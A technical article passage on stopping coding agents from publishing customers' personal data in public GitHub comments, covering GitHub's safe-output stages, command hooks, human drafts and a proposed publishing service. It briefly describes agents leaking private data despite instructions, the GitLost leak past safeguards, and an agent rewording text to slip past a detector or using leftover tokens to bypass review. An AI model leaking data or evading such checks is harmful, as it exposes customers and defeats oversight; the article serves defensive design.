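@dana-p Halvard Moen at Fjordvet reported the same fault from hospital.
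Details: https://support.keller.example/20618
<!-- matched to ticket 20618 -->

user=h.moen@fjordvet.example
ParseError: month "des." not recognised
```

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and GitHub's *Threat Detection* describe most of the stages that follow. The order is approximate.

| Stage | What it looks for | Effect on this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the request | Missing fields, too much text, too many links or mentions | None |
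| Secret removal | Passwords, keys and tokens | None |
| Threat detection | Attacks on the agent, leaked secrets, malicious code | Probably none |
| Count limit | More comments than the maintainers allow | None |
| Cleaning | Hidden text, unsafe HTML, mentions of outsiders | Removes the hidden ticket number |
| Link filter | Websites that aren't on the allowed list | Replaces the link to the ticket |
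| Destination check | Repositories that aren't on the allowed list | None |
| Posting | Nothing further | Publishes the rest |

The public comment still contains Moen's name, employer, email address and hospital stay. The cleaning step removed the ticket number, which was the least harmful detail. It skips code blocks to keep code exact, so it leaves a log in a code block unchanged.

Two stages check for secrets, and several guard against attacks or spam, but none checks for personal data. Threat detection comes closest because it uses a language model, which could interpret the sentence about the hospital. But its default instructions cover only attacks, secrets and malicious code, and it reports each as true or false. The comment contains none of these, so the correct result is "false" for all three.

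The mention filter protects privacy only a little. By default it allows mentions of a project's collaborators and people already involved in the thread. It puts any other @mention in backticks, which stops GitHub from notifying that person but leaves the name readable.

In July 2026 the security company Noma Labs disclosed GitLost, in which content from a private repository reached a public comment despite these safeguards. The Next Web reported that GitHub had neither answered The Register's questions nor added Noma's proposed warning to GitHub's documentation. GitHub's October specification restricts private data from flowing to public places by default, though it's unclear whether GitLost prompted this. The rule concerns data from private repositories, so it may not cover a support ticket.

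### Adding a check for personal data

Maintainers can add their own steps to threat detection. These steps can read the agent's requested comments and code changes before anything appears, so Keller's company could run its own detector there:

```
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
  threat-detection:
    steps:
      - name: Check for personal data
        run: ./check-personal-data.sh /tmp/gh-aw/threat-detection/
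```

The script would have to fail the job when it finds a customer's personal data. The maintainers could also add a question about personal data to the model's instructions, but the model would have no separate field for the answer.

They should also make sure that a finding blocks the comment. GitHub's specification includes a "warn" mode, in which a suspicious comment seems to be posted with a caution notice. That may be acceptable for a dubious link, which readers can avoid clicking, but the notice would not protect Moen and might draw attention to him.

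A blocked comment may still be readable. GitHub passes the agent's requests between jobs as a stored file, and in a public repository anyone with a GitHub account can normally download such files until they expire. Maintainers can also use a "staged" mode, which previews the agent's output in the run summary without posting it, but a public project's readers may see that summary too. A company that wants to check text for personal data should therefore do so somewhere private.

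### Instructions, command hooks and drafts

Outside Agentic Workflows, a check can be an instruction in the prompt, a script that inspects each command, or a person who publishes the agent's draft.

| Check | What it can see | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Everything in the agent's context | Almost none | The model overlooks or misapplies it |
| Command hook | The command, and any files the hook opens | A short delay for each command | The text is somewhere else |
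| Draft for a person | The final text and its destination | Minutes of attention, and a wait | The person approves without reading |

Claude Code reportedly contains an instruction to keep Anthropic-internal information out of public commits and pull requests. Such an instruction has an advantage over every later check because the model has access to the source of each fact. For example, "the vet in Tromsø" may come from a confidential ticket in the model's context, while a detector has only the phrase, which looks ordinary. But in the tests described earlier, agents with similar instructions still leaked information in roughly one in six attempts. An instruction about a company's internal information may also fail to protect its customers unless it explicitly covers them. The instruction is worth including because it is easy to add, but it leaves the decision about what to disclose to the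 same model that wrote the text.

A command hook is a script that the agent's software runs before each command, and it can refuse the command. Unlike a Git hook, it can cover comments as well as commits. Suppose the agent tries to post about Moen in one of these ways:

```
gh issue comment 57 --body "Moen reported this from hospital"
gh issue comment 57 --body-file reply.md
python3 post_reply.py
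```

The hook can read the text in the first command. For the second, it has to open the file, which may not exist yet if the same command line also creates it. The third could post anything, and the hook would have to analyze the program to find out what. A hook that reads only the command would also miss the text in a `git push`, as Anthropic's account email check does. A hook works well for the usual commands, but it can't cover every way of posting while the agent still has a login.

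If the agent had saved the Wokwi issue as a draft for a person to publish, nibzard could have read it before Wokwi's maintainers did. A person reviewing a draft may also recognise a customer who isn't on any list. This works only if the draft is private. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* offers draft pull requests as a setting, but in a public project everyone can read them.

GitHub can also make a job wait until a named reviewer approves it. Maintainers can apply this setting to the jobs that post an agent's output, but the reviewer approves the whole job and has to open the stored requests to see the text. The setting also covers a job that runs before the agent starts, so the reviewer may also have to give approval before there is anything to read.

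### A complete check

Keller's company could combine these methods in a small publishing service. The agent would have read-only access to GitHub and would send every commit, pull request and comment to the service, and only the service could publish them. The company would need to remove the developer's gh login and any tokens with write access from the agent's environment, because the agent could otherwise use them to bypass the service.

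The service first checks on GitHub who owns the repository and whether it is public. It does this just before posting because visibility can change. The company's public projects need stricter rules than its private tracker, and other people's projects need the strictest, since the company can't delete much there. The service always holds a request to create a public repository or make a private one public.

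The service then checks which account will appear as the author of a comment. For a push, it compares the addresses in the author, committer and trailer lines of every new commit with a list of approved addresses. An unknown address may belong to a colleague, a customer or a stranger, so the service shouldn't guess a replacement.

The content check covers everything that will leave the company, including titles, branch names, file names, hidden text and every version of a file in the push. It also opens attachments, because an agent in Agentic Workflows can attach a text file to an issue by giving its location, without loading the contents into its context. The agent may therefore not know that the file contains a customer's record.

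The service first checks the text against patterns and the customer list because these checks are fast. A language model then reads the text along with its destination and the task's purpose. It looks for facts about a person that the readers don't need, and for judgements about anyone's character or motives. If the model or another part of the check fails, the service holds the text. GitHub's threat detection does the same when it can't complete its analysis.

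The service then makes one of three decisions:

- **Pass** means that it publishes the text unchanged.
- **Redact** means that it replaces an isolated item, such as an email address in a log, and checks the result again before publishing.
- **Hold** means that nothing leaves the company until the agent rewrites the text or a person approves it.

Redaction works better for comments than for commits, because replacing a value in a test could break the test. If a commit contains personal data, the service should return the commit to the agent, which can remove the data from every unpublished commit and rerun the tests.

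An agent that can resubmit without limit may find wording that the detector misses. It might change "Halvard Moen" to "H.M. at the vet", which doesn't match the customer list but still identifies him to anyone who knows him. The service should allow one rewrite and then send the text to a person.

### A log without the personal data

One of GitHub's principles for Agentic Workflows is to "log everything", so that maintainers can reconstruct what an agent did. This helps after an attack, but a log of every tool call can also contain every rejected comment. The link filter also records the URLs it removes, which may contain someone's email address.

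The publishing service needs only enough to show what it decided and why:

```
{"id": "c7f20e", "time": "2026-11-20T09:14Z",
 "kind": "comment", "repository": "keller/export",
 "visibility": "public", "decision": "hold",
 "rules": ["customer-list", "health"], "reviewer": null}
```

The ID is random rather than a hash of the comment, because people could guess the text behind a hash, as they can with hashed email addresses. The entry leaves out the ticket number, since "health" next to ticket 20618 would reveal something about Moen to anyone who could look up the ticket. If a person reviews the text, the log can record the reviewer's role, such as "support lead".

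The service can keep a held draft in a separate encrypted store that only the reviewers can open, and delete it after a week or once the agent or a reviewer has dealt with it. Error messages should tell the agent which rule applied without repeating the draft's text. GitHub similarly leaves raw logs out of its public reports on failed workflows because they may contain secrets.

### Two comments through the check

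The harmful comment is the agent's reply about Moen. For comparison, this one names two people harmlessly:

```
@dana-p The export doesn't recognise "des.", the Norwegian abbreviation for December. @anand, you added the month list in commit 5ab20d4. Could you include it there?
```

If the detectors work as intended, the service treats the two comments as follows:

| Step | Comment to Anand | Comment about Moen |
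|---|---|---|
| Destination | The company's public project | The same |
| Identity | The agent's own account | The same |
| Patterns and customer list | No match | Moen's name, employer and email address |
| Language model | Both mentions serve the task | A hospital stay that readers don't need to know about |
| Decision | Pass | Hold |
| Log | "Pass", with no rules | "Hold", with two rules |

Redaction wouldn't have been enough for the comment about Moen, because the hospital stay could identify him even without his name. If the comment had contained only the error and the line with his email address, the service could have replaced the address with `user@example.com` and published the comment.

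The service tells the agent that the comment contains a customer's details and health information. The agent then writes: "@dana-p We can reproduce this. The export doesn't recognise the month 'des.'." This version passes, and dana-p gets a clearer answer without anyone at the company stepping in.

### Whether people will read what they approve

Anyone who has to approve many harmless requests may stop reading them. Developers had already used Claude Code's "don't ask again" option for commands that contained passwords. GitHub's specification also objects that "manual approval gates create bottlenecks", which defeats the purpose of automation. The number of commits is also growing. Willison (2026) cites GitHub's figure of 7.38 billion a month, more than three times as many as before this year's rise.

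If the company's agents write 10,000 comments a month, reading them all at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Few companies would pay for this, and the reviewers would see so few leaks that they would probably start to skim.

It is better to send a person only the uncertain cases. The service can publish a comment that mentions nobody, and return one with a customer's email address to the agent. A person would decide whether "the baker in Hamar" identifies someone, or whether a complaint about a maintainer is fair. If 2% of the comments were uncertain, reviewers would have 200 to read each month, which would take under seven hours. The service should show them where the comment would be posted, which phrase is doubtful and why it held the comment, so that they have a specific question to answer.

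How well the check works depends heavily on the company's threshold for holding text for review. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* warns that too many false positives can make a system unusable. That warning is about filters for the text that agents read, but the same could happen here if the service held every capitalised word. If it held too little, it would publish some leaks that no reviewer had seen.

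The company can look for those by checking a random sample of the comments that passed. If reviewers read 100 and find no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean nearly 300 leaks among 9,800 published comments. A clean sample of 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3%, or around 30 leaks, but would take 33 hours to read.

The company can also test the reviewers by occasionally adding invented leaks to the queue, blocking them from reaching GitHub, and counting how many the reviewers approve. If they approve many, the company should send them fewer cases or give them more time.
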